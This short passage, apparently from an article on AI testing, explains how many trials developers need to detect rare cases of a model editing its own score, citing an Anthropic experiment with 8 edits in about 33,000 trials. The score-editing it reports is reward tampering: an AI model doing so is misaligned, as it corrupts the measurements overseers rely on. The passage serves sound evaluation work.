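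Developers should also record how many times they ran each test. If a model never edits its score in 300 independent trials, its editing rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, there were 8 edits in about 33,000 trials. At that rate, developers would need about 12,400 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one edit.
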